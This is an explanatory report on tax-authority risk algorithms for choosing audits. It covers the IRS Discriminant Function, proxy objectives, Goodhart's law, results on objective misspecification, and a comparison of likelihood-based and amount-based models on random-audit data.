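# Setting the objectives of tax-authority risk algorithms, and the limits of proxy measures

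## How a tax authority chooses which returns to check

Tax authorities use risk algorithms to decide which tax returns to check. A risk algorithm uses the figures on a return, and whatever else the authority holds about the taxpayer, to calculate a risk score, which officials use to rank that return against the rest. Every such algorithm has an objective, the quantity its builders have set it to maximize or minimize, such as the number of errors found or the amount of tax recovered. The objective strongly influences whom the authority audits. It is also hard to choose well, because the authority ultimately wants the right tax from everyone, at a burden people will tolerate, and no database records that.

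A tax authority has to choose which returns to check because taxpayers report their own tax. In the United States, taxpayers or their paid preparers calculate the tax and send the result to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The IRS receives too many returns to check each one, so it accepts most as filed. In fiscal year 2025 it processed almost 162.8 million individual income tax returns, according to WICPA's *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (2026).

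Many returns are wrong. The tax gap is the difference between the tax legally due and the tax paid, and the IRS (2024) projected a gross gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022, about 15 percent of the tax due. It expected late payments and enforcement to bring in about $90 billion of that, leaving a net gap of $606 billion. People who did not file on time accounted for $63 billion of the gross gap, and people who filed but did not pay on time accounted for $94 billion. The remaining $539 billion was underreporting, meaning tax understated on returns filed on time, which audits mainly target.

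Underreporting is concentrated in income that the tax authority cannot check against other records. Barry Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, notes that taxpayers report wages with 99 percent accuracy, since employers withhold tax and send the IRS a record of what they paid. For income with little or no such reporting, including some sole-proprietor, farm and rental income, the net misreporting rate is about 55 percent. These figures are uncertain because the IRS projected the 2022 tax gap largely from audits of 2014 to 2016 returns, lacks data on digital assets and foreign income, among other things, and has delayed the update that should have replaced the estimate.

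The IRS audits very few people relative to a gap of that size. An audit is a check of a return, by letter or in person, that may change the tax due. Jeanne Sahadi of CNN reports in *What are your chances of being audited* that the IRS audited 0.3 percent of filers for tax year 2021. The rate was 0.9 percent for people with incomes of $1 million to $5 million and 6.6 percent for those at $10 million or more, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence* page for fiscal year 2025. The audit rate has also fallen. Big Ideas for Small Business, drawing on the same IRS data book, gives a rate of 0.36 percent of individual returns for tax years 2015 to 2023, while the 2019 edition of *Compliance presence* gave 0.60 percent for 2010 to 2018.

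Staffing limits how many returns a tax authority can check. The IRS had 17,517 employees in auditing and collections in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. New audits also fell. Taxgirl (2026) reports that the IRS opened about 43,000 audits of individuals with incomes above $400,000 in fiscal 2025, down from 58,000 the year before, and about 264,000 of everyone else, down from 329,000.

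### Kinds of check

A correspondence audit is cheap and conducted by letter, usually on one or two items of the return. The taxpayer sends documents, pays, or disputes the finding. An in-person audit, which the IRS calls a field audit when the auditor works from a field office, can cover the whole return and takes far more skilled staff time. The IRS recommended $26.8 billion of additional tax from audits in fiscal 2025, with $19.1 billion from field audits and $7.7 billion from correspondence audits.

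Many of the letters concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a US credit for low-paid workers, which the IRS pays out even when it exceeds the tax they owe. The amount generally depends on how many children in the household pass tests of age, relationship and residency, and the IRS has limited means of verifying these before it pays. In fiscal 2014, 31 percent of the letter audits that the IRS's small-business division closed concerned the credit, according to *IRS Return Selection* (2015), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

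Timing matters as well. Some checks happen before a refund goes out: software looks for arithmetic mistakes and missing forms as returns arrive, and the IRS can hold back a refund while a correspondence audit runs. Others come later. Several months after filing, a matching program compares returns with the reports of banks and employers, and the IRS generally has three years in which to open an audit. A check before the refund protects money that the government still holds, at the price of making an honest claimant wait for it. After the refund, the authority has to get the money back. (The IRS does not count the arithmetic checks or the matching as audits, although either can lead to one.)

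Finally, audits differ in why the authority picked the return. It runs operational audits on returns that look risky, in order to collect or protect tax. It also audits returns chosen at random to measure compliance across the whole population, including honest filers, and these audits supply training data for risk scores. The IRS runs its random audits through the National Research Program, which selected 13,449 individual returns in the year GAO examined. Staff could drop a return from that sample only for reasons such as a death or a natural disaster.

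### From filed return to recorded result

Authorities differ in the details, but a scoring system generally goes through the eight steps below. A dagger marks each step where someone decides, knowingly or not, what the system is for.

1. Choose a target variable.† This is the outcome that the model will learn to predict, such as "error above $200" or "dollars of tax under-reported". IRS policy gives the primary aim of selection as the highest degree of voluntary compliance, which nobody can read off a single audited return, so analysts pick something that an audit does record. That measurable stand-in is a proxy, and it can come apart from the goal. The choice is a real one. The IRS has built one score for the potential change in tax on a return as a whole and a separate one for the probability of unreported income.

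2. Train on labelled cases.† A label is the recorded value of the target variable for a past case, usually the result of an earlier audit. Training adjusts the formula until its scores fit the labels as closely as they can. Somebody has to decide which past cases to include, and if these are only the returns that earlier officials found suspicious, the model will tend to reproduce those officials' idea of suspicious.

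3. Score every return. Computers apply the finished formula as returns come in.

4. Rank the returns, highest score first. With the formula fixed, nobody exercises any discretion here.

5. Cut off the list at the budget.† The authority can audit only as many returns as it has auditors for, and it rarely runs one list for the whole country. The IRS small-business division writes an annual plan that spreads audits across types of return and taxpayer, given the number and location of its staff. A high-scoring return in a crowded category can therefore miss out while a lower-scoring one elsewhere gets in.

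6. Let an examiner screen what is left.† The IRS calls this classification. An experienced auditor reads the return, decides whether it merits an audit, and marks the lines to look at; a manager may still drop it for want of the right auditor nearby. When GAO held focus groups with the staff involved, some said that fairness meant ignoring where a taxpayer lives. Others said they needed the location to judge whether an expense was reasonable. The IRS had not defined the term. Most correspondence audits go through little or none of this reading, because automated rules pick the returns.

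7. Audit. The auditor applies tax law to the evidence and recommends an adjustment (a change in the tax due) or none. At the IRS this cannot be the same person who classified the return.

8. Record the result.† This looks like clerical work. But GAO's *Tax Enforcement*, a 2024 study of the division that handled EITC audits, found that the IRS recorded a "change" when a taxpayer simply failed to answer its letters. Such cases lower the no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no adjustment or a trivial one, and so they make selection look more accurate. The division also used past results to plan its next audits, and GAO warned that it could end up picking the kinds of return whose filers tend not to reply, whether or not they owe anything.

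The people who make these decisions mostly work in different offices. A statistician makes the first two, planners set the budget, examiners do the screening, and whoever designs the case-management codes makes the last. GAO's 2015 study found that the small-business division had no clearly defined objectives for audit selection as a whole.

### The Discriminant Function

The best-documented long-lived system for choosing returns is the Discriminant Function (DIF), which the IRS has used since 1971. Its history appears in *Individual Returns With Large Business Losses and No Income* (2020), a report by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Before DIF, hundreds of the agency's most experienced examiners sorted through millions of returns by hand each year. This work kept them from auditing, and they neither applied a uniform standard nor got through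 all the returns. In 1963 the IRS tried a computer system built on examiners' rules of thumb, but it flagged more returns than the staff could handle and did not make the noncompliance in them easy to find.

DIF replaced the rules of thumb with statistics. Discriminant analysis, the technique behind the name, starts from past cases whose group is already known, say returns that needed a sizeable correction and returns that did not. In its simplest form it looks for the weights that best separate the two groups, so that

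score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a figure taken from the return and each w is its weight. The IRS derives its formulas from random audits, and only a few of its staff have access to the details of how it develops them. It computes a DIF score for every return. The score rates the return as a whole and does not point to a suspect line, which is why a human still has to classify the high scorers.

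According to GAO, 1,552,714 of roughly 145 million individual returns, or about 1 percent, scored above the DIF threshold in fiscal 2013. Examiners reviewed 151,836 of these and sent 138,886 forward for assignment. Managers selected 77,446 for audit, about 5 percent of the returns above the threshold.

When the IRS considers a new DIF formula, it compares the candidate with the existing one on three measures: the no-change rate, the average adjustment, and the "hit rate", which is the share of audits with a tax change above some threshold. A candidate could do better on one measure and worse on another, so someone has to decide which matters more. TIGTA reported in 2019 that, for most classes of return, the returns with the highest DIF scores did not have the highest average assessments. The IRS disagreed with that analysis. Whether the pattern would be a defect depends on whether DIF is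 meant to find returns that are likely to change or returns that will change by a lot.

The IRS has always chosen some returns for audit by methods other than DIF. The small-business division had 33 selection methods when GAO counted them, including tip-offs, data matching and "related pickups", where an auditor working on one return also examines the taxpayer's return for another year or a business partner's return. According to TIGTA, DIF accounted for 45 percent of the division's field audits of individuals in fiscal years 2014 to 2018. GAO, which counted related pickups separately, put DIF's own share of field audits at 22 percent for 2014. For EITC claims, the IRS relies mainly on the Dependent Database, a system that applies rules about where children live and who may claim them.

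### How widely authorities use such systems in 2026

Tax administrations were scoring returns before the practice was called artificial intelligence (AI), so counts of how many use AI depend partly on what is labelled as AI. In 2016, 9 percent of tax administrations reported using it, according to *Tax administration then and now* (2025) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. By 2023 the figure was 69 percent, with another 24 percent putting it in place. The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) finds the strongest uptake in detecting fraud and evasion, and notable uptake in risk assessment.

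GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the main official source on the IRS, reports 126 active AI uses at the agency in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Part of the increase is due to late listing, since 43 of the projects had begun before the first count but were added only afterwards. Tax compliance and fraud detection accounted for 43 of the 126 uses, of which 18 were in operation. In most of these, the software gives a risk score or a recommendation, and an official decides whether to pursue the case.

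India's tax department relies more on cross-checking. The New Indian Express reported in September 2026 that its systems compare income tax returns with goods-and-services-tax (GST) returns, electronic invoices and the electronic permits for goods in transit. India has more than 16.5 million GST taxpayers, and one of these systems, Business Intelligence and Fraud Analytics, produces risk and exception reports from the national GST database. Officers still have to verify the facts and answer for the assessment. The Canada Revenue Agency combines data matching with machine learning and risk scores but has not formally adopted a review of every return, according to a July 2026 article on Mondaq. That article is weaker evidence than an official count because it comes from the tax-litigation trade, which can gain clients by alarming taxpayers.

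In June 2026 Shay Aharonovich, the director of Israel's Tax Authority, said the agency expected to go from scanning 4 percent of filings to scanning all of them, according to Ynet's *Tax Authority to use AI to review all tax reports, chief says*. He added that comparing taxpayers' declarations of capital with other records had already turned up discrepancies of 20 billion shekels, or about $7 billion according to Calcalist's *Israel to scan every tax return with AI*. These discrepancies are mismatches between two sets of figures and do not yet establish that tax is owed.

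A tax authority can scan every return, but it can audit only as many as its staff can handle. The IRS has computed a DIF score for every individual return for decades and still audits well under 1 percent of them. One IRS official told GAO that the agency might shelve an AI model for prioritising returns, because the program it was meant for may no longer have the staff to audit the returns the model selects.

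## Goals, objectives and proxies, and why a measure fails when it is optimised

A tax authority that audits well under 1 percent of returns has to turn what it wants into something a computer can sort by. Suppose it decides to examine landlords more closely and has enough staff for 2,000 audits.

| Term | Meaning | In the landlord case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the authority wants in the end | Every landlord pays the right tax, at a burden people will tolerate |
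| Proxy | A measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly | Adjustments recorded in past audits, standing in for the tax landlords really owed |
| Target variable | The outcome that analysts train a model to predict | Dollars of tax under-reported on one landlord's return |
| Objective | The quantity that the system makes as large or as small as possible | Total predicted under-reporting across the returns it selects |
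| Constraint | A limit that the selection must respect whatever the objective says | At most 2,000 audits, at least 100 of them drawn by chance |
| Performance metric | A number by which people judge the system once it is running | The no-change rate at the end of the year |

People confuse these terms without noticing. A vendor who advertises a model as 90 percent accurate is describing how well it predicts the target variable, which doesn't show whether landlords now pay the right tax. An authority could also improve its no-change rate by picking landlords with small, certain errors, while finding less tax in total. It also matters whether a requirement is an objective or a constraint. If random audits only add points to the objective, a long enough list of promising suspects will displace them, whereas a constraint keeps all 100 random audits in the plan.

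### Whether a measure captures what it claims to

In social science, construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the idea to computer systems. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness or, in a tax office, noncompliance. Analysts infer it from things they can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions. For example, if they use income to measure socioeconomic status, they will wrongly classify a wealthy artist with a low income as poor.

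A measure should first be reliable, meaning it gives similar results for similar inputs. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whom a scoring model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They also cite Britain's Universal Credit benefit system, which counted income over a rolling month. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result. Testing the same claimant with different start dates would have exposed the fault.

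Validity is harder to establish, and it comes in degrees. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, which turn into questions about a noncompliance score without much strain:

- Do the scores look plausible to someone who knows tax returns?
- Do they cover everything relevant and nothing else?
- Do they agree with other measures that have already held up?
- Do they track something they shouldn't, such as the taxpayer's first language?
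- Do they predict related facts that analysts left out of the model, such as later penalties?
- Do they fit what researchers already know, for instance that people under-report more when no employer or bank reports the income?
- What happens to people when the authority acts on them?

Agreement between measures can be misleading. For example, two models trained on the same audit records will tend to agree even where the records are wrong.

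Computer scientists often test a model by checking its predictions on cases they held back from training, but a model can pass that test while measuring the wrong thing. In the United States, health systems used a commercial algorithm to pick patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer et al. (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, but the health systems used its scores as a measure of illness. Black patients had worse access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Fixing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

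Mullainathan, in *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, notes that the algorithm was well calibrated by race for total health costs, so a check against cost, its target variable, would not have revealed the bias. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with the number of chronic conditions, which cut the bias by 86 percent on one measure, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others and could arise in many fields besides health.

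Tax authorities want to find noncompliance, but their models predict adjustments. An adjustment depends on the tax owed, but it can also depend on whether the taxpayer kept receipts, opened the letter or could afford an adviser. When the IRS records an unanswered letter as a "change", the label partly reflects whether taxpayers respond. A model could then predict the label very well partly by identifying people who don't answer their mail.

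This way of checking measures has spread slowly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade other models' output. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that construct validity still receives little attention in AI evaluation, and models how failures compound when one automated stage feeds the next. Return selection also has linked stages, because flawed labels produce flawed scores, and the cutoff is then applied to those scores.

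### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A measure may work well while people only monitor it, but become unreliable once they use it to guide decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy. Britain adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes the experience that followed as troublesome. Central banks were choosing whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, and targeting it to control inflation. By 1975 many of the relationships between these measures and national income had broken down, most severely for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

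Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person account, he calls this a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. Later evidence gave it some support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* describes Andersen's 1985 work on a range of developed economies, which found that the targeted measure of money behaved differently from the untargeted ones in each country. The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Strathern's 1997 rewording.

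The psychologist Donald Campbell drew a more pessimistic law from studying social programs. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one example, police departments were judged by the share of crimes they solved, and a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. According to a researcher Campbell cites, the burglar had probably not committed some of them. Such confessions improved the statistics but made justice worse. Campbell admits that the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

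Goodhart's law is about a relationship in the data breaking down. For a tax authority, this would mean that a suspicious-looking deduction stops being a sign of unpaid tax. Campbell's law also covers damage to the work itself, such as auditors doing worse audits. Goodhart adds that officials who have set a target may tolerate manipulation they can see, because they want to report success.

### Four mechanisms

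Optimising a proxy can break its connection with the goal through noise, extreme values, misread causes or adaptation by other people. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes these four problems, which need different remedies.

Noise is the simplest. Every score misses the true tax by some error, so a return can reach the top of the list because the taxpayer owes a lot or because the model overestimated. Write

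score = true tax + error

with each quantity measured from its average. If the error is independent of the true tax and both follow a bell curve, then

expected true tax = score × V(tax) / (V(tax) + V(error))

where V is the variance, a standard measure of spread. With equal variances the fraction is one half. A return that scores $10,000 above average will therefore owe, on average, $5,000 above average, and the other $5,000 is error. If the error has three times the variance of the true tax, the $10,000 shrinks to $2,500.

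When every return carries the same amount of noise, this discount does not change the ranking. The authority audits the same people, and its only error is a revenue forecast that is too high. The ranking becomes less accurate when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose two groups of taxpayers have the same average and spread of true tax. A landlord in a well-documented group, where the error variance is a third of the true variance, scores $8,000 above average. A landlord who deals in cash, in a group where the two variances are equal, scores $10,000 above average. Their expected true tax is $6,000 and $5,000 above average, respectively, so the landlord with the lower score is the better audit.

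Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids this effect, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four to beat, using Bayes' rule, the source of the discount. I think both are right about the arithmetic, because discounting corrects the forecast and the ranking but cannot supply information that the score never had. A regression fitted to past audit results applies much of the discount automatically if the new returns resemble the old ones.

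This conclusion depends heavily on the bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. Pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal in the case they call weak, and harmful to it in the strong case. Tax data can easily contain huge errors, since a misplaced decimal point turns $4,000 of rent into $400,000. If mistakes of that size are more common than real debts of that size, the very top of the list will consist mostly of typos. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the theory with a formalization that does not require independence.

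Extreme values cause trouble even when nobody has made a mistake. A model might be trained on landlords whose repairs cost between 5 and 40 percent of their rent, a range in which higher repair costs went with more unpaid tax. If a landlord then claims repairs of 300 percent because the building caught fire, the model will give the return an enormous score. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this problem. The formula may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to the flat part of a curve, or the world may really work differently beyond the familiar range. Better data can fix the formula, but in cases like the fire the authority probably needs somebody to read the return. A system that audits from the top of a ranking will keep meeting such cases, because unusual returns end up there.

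TIGTA found that the highest DIF scores often did not lead to the highest assessments. Noise or extreme values could explain this, but so could the choice of what DIF predicts.

A tax authority can use a correlation to choose whom to audit even if it isn't causal, but acting on the correlated factor may not reduce unpaid tax. Suppose that landlords with chaotic records tend both to file late and to under-report. Late filing is then a useful warning sign. If the authority sends reminders and everyone files on time, the records are still chaotic and the tax is still unpaid, but late filing no longer helps identify under-reporters. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the mechanism by saying that intervening on the proxy may fail to affect the goal. The authority could test for this by sending reminders to a random half of landlords and comparing under-reporting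 in the two halves before treating better filing figures as a success.

### Taxpayers who adapt, and secret rules

The remaining mechanism involves people with their own aims. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator picks a measure, and another party sees the choice and acts to raise or lower the measure without changing what the regulator cares about. If landlords learn that repair claims above 40 percent of rent trigger an audit, some will claim 39 percent and others will move the excess to a different line. A tax preparer who works out the threshold can use it for hundreds of clients. An honest landlord whose building burned down will still claim 300 percent, so the rule increasingly catches people who had no reason to avoid it.

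This is the main argument for keeping selection rules secret, and it helps to explain why only a few IRS staff can see how the agency develops its DIF formulas. Secrecy slows adaptation by making the threshold harder to find, but it can't stop it, because taxpayers and advisers see who gets audited and can share what they learn. Secrecy also means that outsiders can't check whether a score measures noncompliance, because they don't know what goes into it.

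But the authority wants taxpayers to adapt in some ways. American wage earners, for instance, can most easily avoid a mismatch with their employers' records by reporting their wages correctly. An authority can safely publish a rule if correct reporting is the easiest way to avoid being flagged, but it has reason to hide a rule that people can satisfy by rearranging numbers.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the classification's label for this last mechanism, "adversarial", is too broad to be much use, and that Goodhart doesn't seem to have been talking about ordinary noise. The second objection is fair as a point of history, but it matters less in a tax office, because noise makes revenue forecasts less accurate whether or not Goodhart's law covers it.

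### Rewarding what can be measured

Economists have a formal argument about measured and unmeasured work, from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A "principal" delegates a job to an "agent" and decides how to pay. Their running example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would squeeze out curiosity and creative thinking. The argument needs these premises:

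1. The job has several parts, and the principal values all of them.
2. The principal can measure some parts but not others.
3. The parts compete for the agent's attention, so more effort on one makes effort on the others more costly.
4. The agent responds to rewards, but will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and will divide it as the principal asks.

Rewarding the measured part then draws effort away from the unmeasured part. In the simplest version, with one part of each kind,

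best reward rate = (B₁ − k × B₂) / (1 + risk term)

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more measured and unmeasured effort, and k is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The risk term grows with the noise in the measure and with the agent's dislike of an uncertain income. Say that unmeasured effort is worth twice as much as measured effort, and each extra hour of measured work displaces half an hour of the other. The top of the fraction is 1 − ½ × 2, or zero, and the principal should offer no reward at all.

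Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a home contractor whose punctuality the owner can measure but whose care the owner cannot. They prove that if a careless job is worthless and the two kinds of effort are interchangeable to the contractor, any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put no effort into care. A fixed wage is therefore best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

A ranking program does not meet these premises, because it has no wage and no attention to divide. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that software has no inherent values, and that conflicts with its users' values arise because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that financial rewards might not change how an AI agent does its work.

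The conclusion still partly holds because the audit budget is fixed. With 2,000 audits, each one spent on a landlord whose errors show up well in the records leaves one fewer for landlords whose errors don't, and this displacement happens without any incentive. The premises do fit the people around the software quite well. Auditors have limited time, can see some results of their work more easily than others, and respond to how managers rate them, which is why staff quotas are a problem in their own right.

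Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies also apply here. When a principal cannot measure something well enough to reward it, a constraint can be used instead. The landlord system's requirement of 100 random audits protects what the authority learns from them without anyone having to put a value on that knowledge. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that rewards for the first don't draw effort away from the second. An authority that rated its random-audit team on dollars recovered would be going against this advice.

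### When leaving something out does harm

Every practical objective leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when this turns from an imperfection into a loss. They imagine a person who hands an objective to a machine, and assume the following:

1. The person values several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
2. The objective mentions only some of them.
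3. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
4. The machine keeps pushing the objective towards its highest possible value.
5. Trade-offs get worse as they go on, so that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (In the mathematics, the set of states that are both feasible and better than any chosen level must be closed and bounded.)
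6. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough for the loss to be severe.

Under these conditions, the person's welfare eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes. Once the machine has made every improvement that requires no trade-off, it can still raise the objective a little by taking resources from an attribute that the objective ignores. Nothing in its instructions makes it stop, so it continues until that attribute reaches its minimum.

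Suppose a tax authority cares equally about tax recovered and the goodwill of honest taxpayers. Each is scored from 0 to 10, and the squares of the two scores can add up to at most 100. The authority starts with goodwill at 9 and recovery at about 4.4, for a total of 13.4, and its system maximizes recovery alone. The total rises to about 14.1 when both scores are about 7.1, then falls to 10 as the system pushes recovery to 10 and goodwill to 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in an example of online content recommendation with four attributes, whichever two the objective includes.

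This applies only partly to selecting returns. Tax authorities certainly value things their objectives omit, and their resources are limited. The assumption of endless optimization fits much less well, because the selector ranks a finite set of returns and stops when the budget runs out. In one year it can do only as much harm as 2,000 badly chosen audits. Human screening, where it happens, helps by removing absurd cases, such as the burned-down building. But an examiner who reads one return at a time may approve 2,000 individually sensible audits without noticing that nearly all of them fall on the same kind of landlord.

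So the direction of drift in the theorem applies to a tax authority, but the prediction of ruin does not. The drift can build up over years as analysts retrain the model and managers keep whichever version scores best on the same incomplete objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. The first is to hold the attributes missing from the objective at their current levels. A tax authority might, for example, maximize recovery on condition that it audits no more honest taxpayers than last year. This works only for attributes that someone has thought of and can measure. The second is to keep revising the objective. Small steps then improve outcomes if the objective always includes whatever people currently care about most at the margin, the machine doesn't waste resources, and people can change the objective or switch the system off before it moves too far.

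An authority's annual audit plan is a natural time to revise its objective, but the information it needs may arrive much later. Tax-gap estimates lag so far behind that even yearly revisions could be based on how taxpayers behaved most of a decade ago.

### The case for an imperfect measure

These problems do not mean that an authority would do better without a score. Somebody has to choose the returns, and an experienced examiner's hunch is also a proxy, though an unwritten one. Before DIF, the IRS sorted returns by hand with no uniform standard. In the noise example, people who appear to owe $10,000 more than average on a score that is half error still owe $5,000 more. If examiners' judgments had three times as much error variance as true variance, the people they picked out for the same apparent $10,000 would owe $2,500 more.

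Campbell also distrusted unaided discretion. He complained that administrators feel they are "playing God" when they draw lots, but not when they use their own "incompetent and partisan judgment based on inadequate and irrelevant information". He thought achievement tests could be good indicators of learning so long as teachers weren't teaching to them. The health-cost case also suggests that a flawed measure need not be replaced with discretion, since the researchers and the manufacturer kept the algorithm and reduced the bias by changing what it predicted.

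Examiners' mistakes differ from person to person and may partly cancel out, whereas a formula repeats its mistake on every return. Examiners are also harder to game, because a taxpayer cannot file just under a threshold that only the individual examiner knows. Whether these advantages outweigh examiners' inconsistency and prejudice depends on the kind of return. An authority can test this by having the formula and the examiners rank the same randomly chosen returns, auditing all of them, and comparing what each ranking would have caught.

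## Likelihood of an error or amount of tax owed

Suppose a tax authority has time for one more audit and two returns to choose between. Return A has a 95 percent chance of a $300 error, and return B has a 30 percent chance of a $10,000 error. A system that ranks returns by the likelihood of an error puts A first, but one that ranks them by the expected amount puts B first, because 30 percent of $10,000 is $3,000, while 95 percent of $300 is $285.

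Each ranking is correct for its own objective. An authority that audited 1,000 returns like A would find errors on about 950 and recover $285,000. If it audited 1,000 returns like B instead, it would recover about $3 million, but about 700 people would go through an audit that found nothing.

Statisticians call the prediction of a category classification and the prediction of a quantity regression. (The IRS also uses "classification" for an examiner's reading of a return, which is a different thing.) Analysts can train both kinds of model on the same past audits, with different labels. For a classifier, they reduce each audit to a yes or no, such as whether the taxpayer understated the tax by more than $200. The risk score then estimates

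P(adjustment > $200)

For a regression model, or regressor, they keep the dollar figure, and the score estimates the average adjustment on returns like this one:

P(error) × average size of an error

with overpaid tax counting as a negative amount. The yes-or-no label discards the size of the error, so $201 and $200,000 both count as a yes.

### A test on random audits

The most detailed public comparison is *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration with the Treasury and the IRS. It used the results of about 71,900 random audits of individual returns from 2010 to 2014. Because the audits were random, they included returns that no examiner would have found suspicious, so the researchers could see what almost any selection method would have caught.

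They trained each model on three-quarters of the audits, which they also used to tune its settings, and had it rank the remaining quarter. They then took returns from the top of the ranking until they reached 0.644 percent of filers, the average audit rate in those years. Nationally, that comes to about 1.125 million audits. They judged each list by four measures:

- Revenue is the sum of the adjustments on the selected returns, scaled up to the whole country for an average year.
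- The no-change rate is the share of selected returns with no understatement above $200.
- Overlap with the oracle is the share of selected returns that an oracle would also have selected. The oracle is an imaginary selector that knows every audit result in advance and takes the largest adjustments first.
- Cost is what the IRS would spend on auditors' time, estimated from the hours and pay recorded in past operational audits.

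The IRS keeps its formulas confidential, so the researchers approximated its traditional approach with linear discriminant analysis, the technique behind DIF. They compared this with two more flexible methods. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts returns through a series of yes-or-no questions. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Both can pick up combinations of figures that a weighted sum misses.

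| Method | What it predicts | Revenue | No-change rate | Overlap with oracle | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | Likelihood | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | 9% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Likelihood | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | 0% | $0.08 billion |
| Gradient boosting | Likelihood | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | 0% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Amount | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | 23% | $0.50 billion |
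| Gradient boosting | Amount | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | 22% | $0.50 billion |
| Oracle | Known in advance | $29.40 billion | 0% | 100% | $0.33 billion |

More than 96 percent of the random-forest classifier's audits would have found an error, but the average audit would have raised about $2,700, half the $5,400 from the older linear discriminant. The random-forest regressor, which predicted the amount owed instead of the likelihood of an error, averaged $9,100. With the same type of model and the same number of audits, it raised more than three times as much revenue as the classifier.

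Even the regressor found only about a third of what the oracle did. Some of that gap would remain with any model, because a filed return doesn't contain enough information to identify every large error.

The dollar figures are best read as comparisons between methods. They are based on the line-by-line examinations that the IRS gives to returns in its random sample, whereas most operational audits look at only a few issues. They also include some tax that an auditor would recommend but the IRS would never collect. And random audits miss some evasion by people with high incomes, so the labels are least reliable where the largest debts are likely to be.

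### Why the more accurate classifier collected less

In the random audits, errors were more common at higher incomes, and the average adjustment was largest in the top tenth of incomes. Yet the random-forest classifier selected almost nobody from the top fifth and concentrated on lower-middle and middle incomes. Gradient boosting did much the same.

Black and colleagues attribute this to errors on high-income returns being harder to predict. Suppose that 60 percent of high-income returns are wrong but nothing on them shows which, so each scores about 60 percent. Only 40 percent of middle-income returns are wrong, but some have a pattern that strongly suggests an error, and those score 97 percent. An authority that can audit fewer than one return in 150 may fill its list with these middle-income returns and never reach the high earners, even though high earners' returns are wrong more often.

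A linear formula is worse at isolating the telltale pattern. Its scores follow broad tendencies, such as the rise in errors with income, so it selects returns where the errors are also larger. The linear discriminant therefore seems to have raised more money partly because it was worse at finding near-certain errors.

An authority could keep a classifier and raise the threshold for what counts as an error. In the example, a threshold of $500 would put B ahead of A, because a $300 error would no longer count. When Black and colleagues set the threshold at $10,000, the random-forest classifier selected high earners almost exclusively and raised $10.1 billion, about as much as the regressor. A $5,000 threshold raised $6.48 billion but moved audits even further towards lower incomes, so raising the threshold does not always shift audits towards higher incomes.

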